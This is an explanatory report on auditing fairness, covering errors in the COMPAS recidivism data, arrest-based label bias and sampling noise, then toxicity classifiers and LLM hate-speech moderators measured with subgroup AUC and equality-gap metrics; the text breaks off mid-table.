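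The rule added 998 people who reoffended without adding comparable people who did not. Among people scored in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% reoffended, compared with 99% or 100% in later quarters. In the whole file, 3,251 of 7,214 people (45.1%) reoffended. Without the extra 998, the figure is 2,253 of 6,216 (36.2%). Barenstein also tried an earlier cutoff, in mid-January 2014, and got 36.3%, so the exact cutoff date makes little difference to the rate.

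Northpointe reanalyzed the file without noticing the problem. So did Flores and colleagues, and the reoffending rates they reported for each risk level are therefore too high.

### Which figures moved

The table compares the two versions of the file, using figures calculated from Barenstein's counts. Each cell gives the figure for black defendants first, then the figure for white defendants.

| | Original file | Corrected file | Original gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) |
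|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| False positive rate | 45% / 23% | 45% / 23% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28% / 48% | 28% / 49% | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| Medium or high score | 59% / 35% | 57% / 32% | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Positive predictive value | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Reoffended despite a low score | 35% / 29% | 27% / 22% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 64% / 67% | 62% / 69% | 3.2 | 6.5 |

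The false positive rate covers only people who did not reoffend, so removing 998 people who did cannot affect it. The false negative rate could have changed, but it barely did, because 37.6% of the 998 had a low score, compared with 37.3% of the other people who reoffended.

PPV mixes the two kinds of people. Among black defendants, the correction cuts true positives from 1,369 to 969 and leaves the 805 false positives where they were. Writing PPV as odds separates the part that moved from the part that did not:

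PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

For black defendants, TPR / FPR is 1.61 in both files, but the odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), fall from 1.06 to 0.75, so PPV falls too. PPV falls further for white defendants, which widens the gap between the groups. It falls further because the wrongly included people were 33% of the white defendants who reoffended and 29% of the black defendants who did.

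ProPublica's verdict holds on both the original and corrected files, but Northpointe's is less secure on the corrected one. With a tolerance of 5 points, COMPAS passes the tests of predictive parity and equal accuracy on the original file and fails both on the corrected file. The evidence that it fails predictive parity is not strong, since the 95% interval for the PPV gap runs from about 2 to 10 points. That failure also doesn't help ProPublica's argument, because a medium or high score was wrong more often for white defendants than for black ones.

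The drop in both groups probably matters more to a judge than the gap between them. In the corrected file, 52% of defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, down from 61% in the original. Barenstein estimates that people who reoffended begin to outnumber those who did not at a score of almost 7, compared with just above 5 in the original file. So at most of the medium scores (5 to 7), fewer than half of defendants reoffended.

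Barenstein fixed only this error. ProPublica also dropped the last 756 people on its list without giving a reason, and it estimated that it had matched nearly 4% of people to the wrong records.

### Defendants outside the two largest groups

The file has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 papers that used COMPAS data and could reconstruct what 59 of them did with these categories. In 38 papers the researchers discarded some groups, in 20 they merged groups, and in one they kept all six. The 59 papers used eight different procedures, and 53 ended up with two groups. Only the paper that kept all six categories treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

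The choice of comparison group makes little difference to the dispute over black defendants. Keeping only black and white defendants gives a gap of 21.4 percentage points in false positive rates, and merging everyone who is not black into one group gives a gap of 22.8 points.

The effect is larger for defendants who are neither black nor white. Subtracting the black and white defendants from ProPublica's totals leaves 1,064 people, with a false positive rate of 19% and a false negative rate of 58%, compared with 23% and 48% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore rated people in this group who reoffended as low risk even more often than it did white defendants who reoffended, and the 10-point difference would fail a 5-point tolerance. A researcher who discards this group misses the difference, while one who merges it with white defendants reports a combined false negative rate of about 51%,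 which is wrong for both groups.

Researchers have a statistical reason for avoiding the smallest groups. The standard error of a rate r measured on n people is

√(r × (1 − r) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For 30 people and a rate of 0.3, the standard error is 0.084 and the interval is plus or minus 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. A false positive rate is harder still to measure, because only the people who did not reoffend count towards it. At the corrected base rate, that would be about 19 of the 30, and the interval widens to 21 points each way. For the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, it is 2.3 points. To get within 5 points at a rate of 0.3, an auditor needs about 320 people who did not reoffend, which means a group of around 500.

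Simson and colleagues accept that this has no easy solution. They recommend reporting the uncertainty for small groups instead of removing those groups. The result for a group of 30 will usually be inconclusive, but a reader can see that nobody has shown the tool to be fair to that group.

The file's race categories are also questionable. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the file treats Hispanic as a race, while official US statistics treat it as an ethnicity. The paper also cites a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as black.

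### Arrest as a stand-in for reoffending

A larger objection, from Bao and colleagues, is that the label records arrests and so misses more reoffending in groups that police watch less closely. The corrected Broward counts illustrate the possible effect. Suppose that white defendants in fact reoffended as often as black defendants (43%), but that police caught every black defendant who reoffended and only about 70% of the white ones. Then 269 of the 1,488 white defendants whom the file lists as not reoffending did reoffend. If COMPAS gave those 269 people medium or high scores as often as it gave them to the white defendants who were caught, 138 of the 349 white defendants counted as false positives had in fact reoffended.

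| | Black defendants | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, by behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 43% | 30% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 49% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 49% | 69% |

Lax policing of white defendants would have raised their measured false positive rate from 17% to 23%. The real gap in false positive rates between the groups would then be about 27 points, larger than the one ProPublica reported. The gap in PPV would change more and reverse direction. Based on defendants' actual behavior, a medium or high score would be right 69% of the time for white defendants and 55% of the time for black defendants, so Northpointe's defense, which relies on PPV, would fail.

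This case is extreme because it attributes the entire difference in base rates to policing. It also assumes that a person's score is unrelated to whether police catch them. The people whom police watch closely probably have more past arrests and therefore higher scores. Those who escape arrest would then have lower scores, so the measured false positive rate would rise by less. A wrongful arrest, by contrast, counts a person who did nothing as having "reoffended", which makes a high score look more accurate for the group that police arrest too readily.

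Researchers disagree about how biased arrests are. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, consider arrest for violent crime the least biased label available, because police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug use. They add that surveys of crime victims show essentially the same racial differences as official records. Bao and colleagues cite later research that found racial differences even in how often violent offenses lead to arrest. However, ProPublica still found a 20-point gap in false positive rates when it counted only violent reoffending, so the gap does not depend on drug or public-order arrests.

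Many risk tools also use past arrests as an input. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three arrests in a black man's past meant only that he had been living in the city, while three in a white man's past were a bad sign. A tool that counts both records equally will overestimate the black man's risk, and if police keep arresting him for trivial things, the label will include those arrests and make the score look accurate.

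### People who stay in jail

A person in custody has little opportunity to reoffend, so ProPublica did not count time spent in jail or prison for the original offense. It required two years of observed freedom for people who had not reoffended, but not for people who had. For example, someone scored in January 2013 who served 18 months and did not reoffend had only 21 months of freedom on record by the end of March 2016. ProPublica left that person out, but would have included them if they had reoffended a month after release.

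The loss is considerable near the cutoff. Barenstein found that about 90% of non-reoffenders scored before mid-January 2014 had a record of two years out of custody. By 1 April the share had fallen to 71%. The corrected file still has this problem.

Leaving out people who served long sentences can change the false positive rate, which the 998 extra reoffenders could not. Suppose 450 of 1,000 people who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, a rate of 45%. If the data omits 100 of the 1,000, and 70 of those 100 had such scores, the measured rate is 380 out of 900, or 42%. The measured rate could plausibly be too low in this way, because a long criminal record tends to lead to both a long sentence and a high score. If courts jail one group for longer than another, the gap between the groups' false positive rates also changes.

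Detention may also change what people do later. Barenstein cites research by Cowgill, who used the same data and found that longer detention before trial affected reoffending. A judge who detains someone because of a high score could therefore change whether the prediction turns out to be correct. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know who was in jail and when, but Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the file does not clearly show whether a defendant was detained or released before trial.

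The label's two-year window doesn't fit bail decisions either. A judge needs to know what a defendant might do before trial, but Bao and colleagues note that the label includes arrests made after the case closed.

Fabris and colleagues surveyed research on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found COMPAS data in 81 articles, more than any other dataset except Adult. Many of these articles use the data only to compare technical methods. Bao and colleagues advise against this and recommend well-designed simulations for researchers with no particular interest in criminal justice. One of them had reviewed several papers whose authors treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the data codes it as "positive". Equal opportunity then means that people who reoffend are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group. Other researchers still find the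 file useful. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, used it to test a method for compromising between calibration and equal error rates, while acknowledging that metrics based on recorded outcomes can perpetuate bias when the records are skewed.

### Retesting on resampled data

Even with perfect labels, an audit of a new model depends on which people are in the test set. Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty measured this effect in *Robustness of Fairness*. They took the 6,150 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, trained models on 5,000 of them and held back 1,150 for testing. From those 1,150 they drew 800 new test sets of the same size at random, allowing repeats within each set. They did this for 12 versions of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Some versions used race, and some were adjusted to equalize error rates.

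For each test set, they measured accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between black and white defendants. The basic model without race was 62% accurate on average and had a gap of 22 points. Adding race as an input raised the gap to 38 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Across the 800 test sets, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points for accuracy and about 4.5 points for the gap.

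The standard error formula predicts this difference. Accuracy is based on all 1,150 people, but each group's true positive rate is based only on its members who reoffended, roughly 350 black and 180 white defendants. The gap between the two true positive rates also combines the sampling error of both.

This much noise could not plausibly explain a gap of 22 points, but it could explain a small one. A model with no real gap would still show one of more than 5 points about a quarter of the time on a test set of this size. The models that Kamp and colleagues had adjusted for fairness had average gaps of 3 to 5 points, about what chance alone would produce. The variance of the gap also fell after adjustment, but the gap probably did not become more stable. Kamp and colleagues measured the gap's absolute value, and taking the absolute value of a number that varies around zero reduces its variance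 by nearly two thirds, which accounts for most of the fall they observed.

Chance also affects the result when a researcher trains the model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, reports that individual models trained on COMPAS data had "radically different" error rates for the same groups. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 points. The thesis concludes that researchers who compare a handful of individual models may be reporting unfairness that averaging would remove. This is a good reason to distrust a single trained model, but it does not affect ProPublica's finding, which was about the scores that Northpointe's tool gave to real defendants. Averaging also cannot remove the conflict between metrics that unequal base rates create.

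### Other tools and other courts

The best comparison with Broward County comes from the federal courts. Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a 15-item tool, to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction. Skeem and Lowenkamp tested it on 33,074 people, matching each black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offense. They followed each person for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average. Police rearrested 31% of the black group and 24% of the white group.

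One study applied the kind of test that Northpointe favored and similarly found that a given score meant nearly the same chance of arrest for black and white people. For violent arrests, the AUC was 0.72 for black people and 0.75 for white people. Black people had higher scores on average, and criminal history accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

Skeem and Lowenkamp found that adding race to a model that already included the score did not significantly improve the prediction of arrest when all offenses were counted together. Race would have been significant at the usual level of 0.05, but they used 0.001 because even trivial differences are significant at 0.05 in a sample this large. For violent arrest, race was significant even at 0.001, and the score somewhat overestimated the risk of white people.

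Matching also affected the result. In the full sample of 48,475 people, where the black group was younger and more often male, race was significant for any arrest too. The odds of arrest were 19% lower for a white person than for a black person with the same score. The matched sample is better for isolating the effect of race, but an auditor needs the full sample to find out whether officers can interpret a score the same way for the black and white people they actually supervise.

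Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which developed the PCRA. U.S. Courts later summarized the study as finding "no evidence" of racial bias in the test, a stronger claim than the "little evidence" in the original abstract. But the same team later found that the PCRA overestimates reoffending among older people, according to a Palo Alto University summary, and had earlier found the same for women.

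The federal data would also produce a smaller conflict between metrics. Under Chouldechova's identity, the size of that conflict depends on the ratio of the groups' odds of reoffending. The ratio is 1.4 in the federal data, where the base rates are 31% and 24%, and 1.7 in the corrected Broward file. The same tool could therefore look fairer in the federal system than in Broward County without treating anyone differently.

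There is little evidence on other tools. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 53 studies covering 19 risk tools in US corrections. Only three of the studies allowed a comparison of accuracy by race, and all three found similar accuracy for black and white people. The category "high risk" also differs between tools. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for people in that category ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool.

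## Toxic comment classifiers tested with five metrics and two test sets

Toxicity classifiers score text, so an auditor has to decide what makes a comment belong to a group, whereas the Broward County file used to audit COMPAS records each defendant's race. Toxicity labels are also more subjective than arrests, because a comment counts as toxic only if enough raters say so. The result of an audit can change depending on how the auditor defines the groups, how many raters must call a comment toxic, and whether the test set contains real comments or sentences written for the test.

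Websites use toxic comment classifiers to hide comments or send them to a moderator. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

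### How identity words come to count as toxic

Toxicity classifiers are trained on comments that people have rated, and they learn whatever predicts the ratings. Comments that attack a group often name it, so group names become predictors of toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) measured this pattern in Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million online comments with toxicity ratings. For about 450,000 of them, raters also marked which groups the comment mentions. Jigsaw used the data in a public competition, so some papers call it the Jigsaw dataset.

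| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |

The odds of being toxic are about 4.6 times as high for comments that mention gay or lesbian people as for comments in general. Yet 72% of these comments are harmless. A classifier that relies on single words will raise the toxicity score of any sentence containing "gay". Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" was classified as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

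When base rates differ this much, even a classifier that agreed with the raters about every comment would fail demographic parity. Metrics that compare comments with the same label are more useful.

### Comments about a group and comments by its members

Researchers in this field usually group comments by the people they mention, whoever wrote them. The group "gay" therefore includes a stranger's insult against gay people but not a gay man's comment about football. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) groups comments this way because its datasets contain no information about the commenters. Unlike the racial categories in the COMPAS file, these groups overlap. In the paper's test set, 40% of the comments that mention men also mention women.

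This choice affects whom the audit protects. A classifier silences the writer when it flags a harmless comment, and leaves the people under attack exposed when it misses an abusive one. An audit by mention can show that a website suppresses discussion of gay people or leaves abuse of them online, but not that it suppresses comments by gay people, except where they write about being gay. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which Perspective was more likely to rate harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. An auditor has to know who wrote the tweets to find such a difference.

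### The five metrics

Borkan and colleagues wanted metrics that do not depend on a decision threshold, because websites choose their own thresholds or use the scores to sort comments. They divided the test set into four parts. The subgroup is all comments that mention a given group, split into toxic (S+) and non-toxic (S−) comments. The background is all other comments, split into toxic (B+) and non-toxic (B−) comments. Each metric compares the scores of two comments drawn at random, one from each of two parts.

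| Metric | Formula | What a poor value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(S+ scores above S−) | Low: the classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(B+ scores above S−) | Low: harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments about other things |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(S+ scores above B−) | Low: toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments about other things |
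| Positive Average Equality Gap (AEG) | P(S+ scores above B+) − 1/2 | Above 0: toxic comments about the group score higher than other toxic comments. Below 0: lower |
| Negative AEG | P(S− scores above B−) − 1/2 | Above 0: harmless comments about the group score higher than other harmless comments. Below 0: lower |

"Positive" means toxic, and a tie counts as half. The best value is 1 for the AUCs and 0 for the AEGs, which run from −0.5 to 0.5. Borkan and colleagues also define the AEG as an area between two curves, but that definition gives the opposite sign. The formulas above match the signs in their results.

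The positive AEG is the difference between the group's true positive rate and the background's, averaged over all thresholds. It is zero if equal opportunity holds at every threshold. It can also be zero when equal opportunity does not hold, because a gap in one direction at low thresholds can cancel a gap in the other direction at high ones.

Twelve invented comments are enough to compute all five by hand.

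| | Scores of non-toxic comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Subgroup | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 |

Each metric compares nine pairs:

- Subgroup AUC: all nine pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.
- BPSN AUC: the harmless subgroup comment at 0.65 outscores the toxic background comment at 0.60. The other eight pairs are in order, so it is 8/9, or 0.89.
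- BNSP AUC: all nine pairs are in order, so it is 1.
- Positive AEG: the toxic subgroup comment scores higher in eight pairs, so it is 8/9 − 1/2, or 0.39.
- Negative AEG: the harmless subgroup comment scores higher in all nine pairs, so it is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50.

At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier's only mistake is flagging the harmless subgroup comment that scored 0.65. The false positive rate is 33% for the subgroup and zero for the background. At 0.68, its only mistake is missing the toxic background comment that scored 0.60, so the false negative rate is zero for the subgroup and 33% for the background. An auditor who measured false positives at 0.55 would report that the classifier censors discussion of the group, while one who measured false negatives at 0.68 would report that it protects the group better than it protects everyone else. No threshold classifies all 12 comments correctly,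 which is why the BPSN AUC is below 1.

If the score of 0.65 were 0.55, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.60 would classify every comment correctly and all three AUCs would be 1, but the AEGs would not change.

### Which bias each metric detects

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven patterns of scores and computed the metrics for each.

| How the subgroup's scores differ | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
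|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C. Much higher, with more toxic comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D. Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E. Toxic and harmless comments closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
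| G. More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Only the AEGs clearly detect pattern A. Whether the pattern matters depends on how a website uses the scores. If the website deletes everything above a well-placed threshold, it treats the subgroup and the background alike. If it sorts comments by score and shows the least toxic first, harmless comments about the subgroup appear further down the page.

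Patterns B and C give identical results, although the subgroup in C has many more toxic comments than harmless ones. Every formula specifies the label of each comment in a pair, so the ratio of toxic to harmless comments doesn't affect the result. This is useful with real data, where the share of toxic comments varies a lot between groups. In pattern E, the two AEGs have opposite signs, and an auditor who averaged them would get zero.

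None of the five metrics detects pattern F. A threshold midway between the scores of toxic and harmless comments still separates the two for every group. But a website that set its threshold just below the score of the lowest-scoring toxic comment in the background would catch all the toxic background comments and miss some of the abuse aimed at the group.

### Two versions of Perspective on two test sets

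Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw then compared the first version of Perspective's classifier with the sixth, the latest at the time. Jigsaw had trained the sixth version on extra non-toxic comments containing certain identity words, so that those words would no longer predict toxicity.

The first test set had 77,000 simple sentences, which the team generated by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. Half were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever term they contained.

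| Word | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
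| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored above a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98. An auditor who compared only the AUC within each group, as Northpointe did to defend COMPAS, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Whether the new training data appears to have worked also depends on the metric. It removed most of the problem as measured by BPSN AUC, but negative AEG changed little for "gay" and got worse for "bisexual", "queer" and "black". In version 6, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" still scored higher than 95% of the other harmless sentences, though it no longer scored higher than many toxic ones. The BPSN result is more relevant for a website with one threshold.

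The main results on the second test set, Civil Comments, matched those on the templates. Harmless comments about frequently attacked groups scored too high, and largely the same identities had the worst results. Bias was strongest for comments about black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people.

But the real comments showed more bias than the templates, and a different kind. On the templates, both toxic and harmless sentences with "homosexual" scored too high, as in pattern B. On the real comments, the negative AEG tended to be above zero and the positive AEG below it, as in pattern E. So the classifier was worse at telling abuse from ordinary discussion when a comment mentioned a group, a problem that the simple template sentences could not reveal.

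The improvement was also smaller on real comments. Version 6 did better for most identities on comments under 100 characters, but not for black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no training data. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions hardly differed. The templates and the method for reducing bias came from the same earlier paper, and Jigsaw had added most of the new data to short comments, so the templates tested the classifier where it was most likely to have improved.

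Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, tried a similar remedy on small classifiers of their own. For a two-layer neural network trained on the original data, they reported false positive rates of 3% for comments that mention an identity and 1% for others, and false negative rates of 8% and 3% respectively. A classifier with error rates that low must have an AUC of at least 0.89, but they reported 0.76, so at least one of these figures is not what its name suggests.

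The false negative figures make sense if they give missed toxic comments as a share of all comments in the group, not just the toxic ones. Toxic comments were 14.9% of those that mention an identity and 6.8% of the rest. On that reading, the classifier missed about 54% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and 44% of those that don't, and the almost threefold disparity in the reported figures comes mostly from the difference in base rates.

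After the training data was balanced, the false positive rates rose to 11% and 6%. The ratio between them fell, but the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 5, so balancing looks like an improvement only if an auditor reports the ratio.

### Raters from different groups

The labels in Civil Comments come from crowd workers, who may know little about the people a comment discusses. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of US raters judge the same 25,500 comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five raters from each pool judged every comment.

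On average, the pools of raters barely differed. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.99 times those of African American raters, and chance could explain the second difference. But the pools disagreed more on some individual comments, in both directions. For about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

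One commenter wrote sarcastically that a man was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white, and the votes were reversed. A classifier that flags both comments has one true positive and one false positive whichever pool's ratings are taken as correct. Its error rate is therefore the same for both pools, but the comment that counts as wrongly flagged is different.

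Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's ratings and compared all three with Perspective. Besides template sentences and Civil Comments, they used HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing hate-speech detectors.

| Classifier | AUC on template sentences | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control raters' labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
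| Trained on LGBTQ raters' labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American raters' labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was the best of the three on HateCheck and the worst on Civil Comments. The Civil Comments labels came from a general crowd that may be wrong, so ranking last there doesn't show that the model is worse at rating real comments. Perspective came first on two test sets and last on HateCheck. Part of its low AUC on HateCheck comes from a difference in definitions, because HateCheck counts abuse of a person as non-hateful unless it targets a protected group, while Perspective should give any serious insult a high score.

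On template sentences, the LGBTQ raters' model had a better BPSN AUC than the control model for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The African American raters' model did better than the control model for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Raters from one minority therefore do not necessarily produce fairer labels for another.

### Careful labels and cheap ones

Careful labels are expensive, so developers often combine a few of them with many cheap ones. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) simulated this with Civil Comments. They kept the human labels for about 46,000 comments and replaced the labels for another 879,000 with the output of classifiers that they had stopped training early. These noisy labels exaggerated the biases in the human labels.

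Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the clean labels gave the highest overall AUC, 94.9%, compared with about 94.3% for training on the clean labels alone. It also gave the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs, but training on the clean labels alone gave the best negative AEG. The subgroup and BPSN AUCs tend to improve whenever a classifier becomes more accurate, but a classifier that assigned scores at random would have a perfect negative AEG of zero.

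The choice of metric thus determines which training method looks fairest, but the differences in negative AEG were tiny. Under every method, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity scored higher than another harmless comment about 68% of the time. When Nanda and colleagues made the noisy labels slightly better, most of fine-tuning's accuracy advantage disappeared. Human errors may also follow different patterns from those of a half-trained classifier.

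### Audits by dialect

Testing by dialect examines how a classifier treats the people who write comments. The best-known work on this is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) by Maarten Sap and colleagues. According to Goyal and colleagues, it showed that Perspective is more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. Metrics based on which groups a comment mentions cannot detect this difference, because a comment in the dialect need not mention any group.

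Sap and colleagues also prompted some raters to think about dialect and race, and traced racial bias in classifiers to raters' different understandings of the same words. Any audit that relies on the raters' labels can miss this bias. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 comments are toxic in each of two dialects, but raters misread one dialect and label 200 of every 1,000 comments in it toxic, including the 100 that are. A classifier that copies the raters perfectly would have a measured false positive rate of zero in both dialects, but it would wrongly flag 100 of the 900 harmless comments in the misread dialect, or 11%.

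An auditor can avoid relying on the labels by comparing how often the classifier flags each dialect. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Davidson and colleagues of a classifier trained on labels from experts. The classifier flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white users. This comparison tests demographic parity, which cannot separate bias from a real difference in what people write. Better labels from raters who know the dialect would help separate the two.

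The same problem arises between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or what text they saw, so outsiders who measure such gaps cannot trace their cause.

### Similar accuracy, different fairness

All these experiments compare only a few classifiers, and chance in training can change which one looks fairest. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 pretrained language models, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, a smaller set of social media posts. They compared true positive and false positive rates between texts that mention religion, race or gender and texts that do not. Their metric, the violation of equalized odds, is the larger of the two gaps.

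The models were close in accuracy but differed in this gap by up to 10 points on Civil Comments and 15 on HateXplain. Changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and some starting weights, could have as large an effect. With different seeds, the model DeBERTa-large's accuracy on HateXplain, averaged over toxic and harmless texts, stayed between 79% and 80%, while its gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. Larger models had slightly smaller gaps on average, but the correlation was weak. On Civil Comments, but not on HateXplain, more training data kept reducing the gap after accuracy had stopped improving.

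The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the groups. For BERT, a widely used model, the gap on Civil Comments was 18 points for comments that mention any religion, but 6 for comments about Jews, 10 for Christians and 20 for Muslims. The gap was 13 points for men and 12 for women, each measured against comments that do not mention that sex. An auditor who compared comments about men with comments about women would probably find little difference, and would miss that the classifier does worse on comments that mention either sex.

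Baldini and colleagues then adjusted BERT's scores to reduce the gaps. The gap for religion fell from 18 points to 8, and the gap for Muslims fell from 20 to 11. The overall gap for gender halved from 10 to 5, but the gap for comments about LGBT people stayed at 15. An auditor who looked only at the overall gender figure would not have noticed that the LGBT gap was unchanged.

### Language models as moderators

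Companies and researchers now often ask a large language model whether a text is hateful instead of training a classifier. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four Chinese models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on HateCheck overall. To compare groups, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

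For each template, they recorded whether the model made an error for one group and subtracted its average error rate for the other six groups. The mean of these differences across templates is the group's excess error. Every group appears in the same templates, so the excess cannot come from one group having harder sentences.

Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women much more often, with an excess false negative rate of 8.3 points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. A gap this large barely affects the overall score. With seven groups of equal size, an extra 8.3 points for one group raises the total false negative rate by 1.2 points and lowers balanced accuracy by 0.6 points.

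The models' explanations suggest that this may be because they treat some hostile sentences about women as personal rather than as attacks on a group. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song compared Hy4's explanations for 30 templates. In 22 of them, the explanations described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a human moderator would read them.

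Some of the gap may come from HateCheck's labels. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's gender identity, so a reader could reasonably see a threat to murder "that woman" as violent but not as hatred of women. This does not explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gaps for women shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though these changes could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess false negative rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Adding a definition to the prompt therefore changes the moderator being audited.

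False positives depended much more on the choice of test sentences. On all of HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the matched templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The matched templates show whether the group's name alone changes the verdict, but the full set is still the right one for testing whether a moderator would censor people who use reclaimed slurs.

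Other audits from 2026 differ on which groups fare worst. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, on 7,838 samples. F1 combines precision with recall (the true positive rate).

| Target of the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
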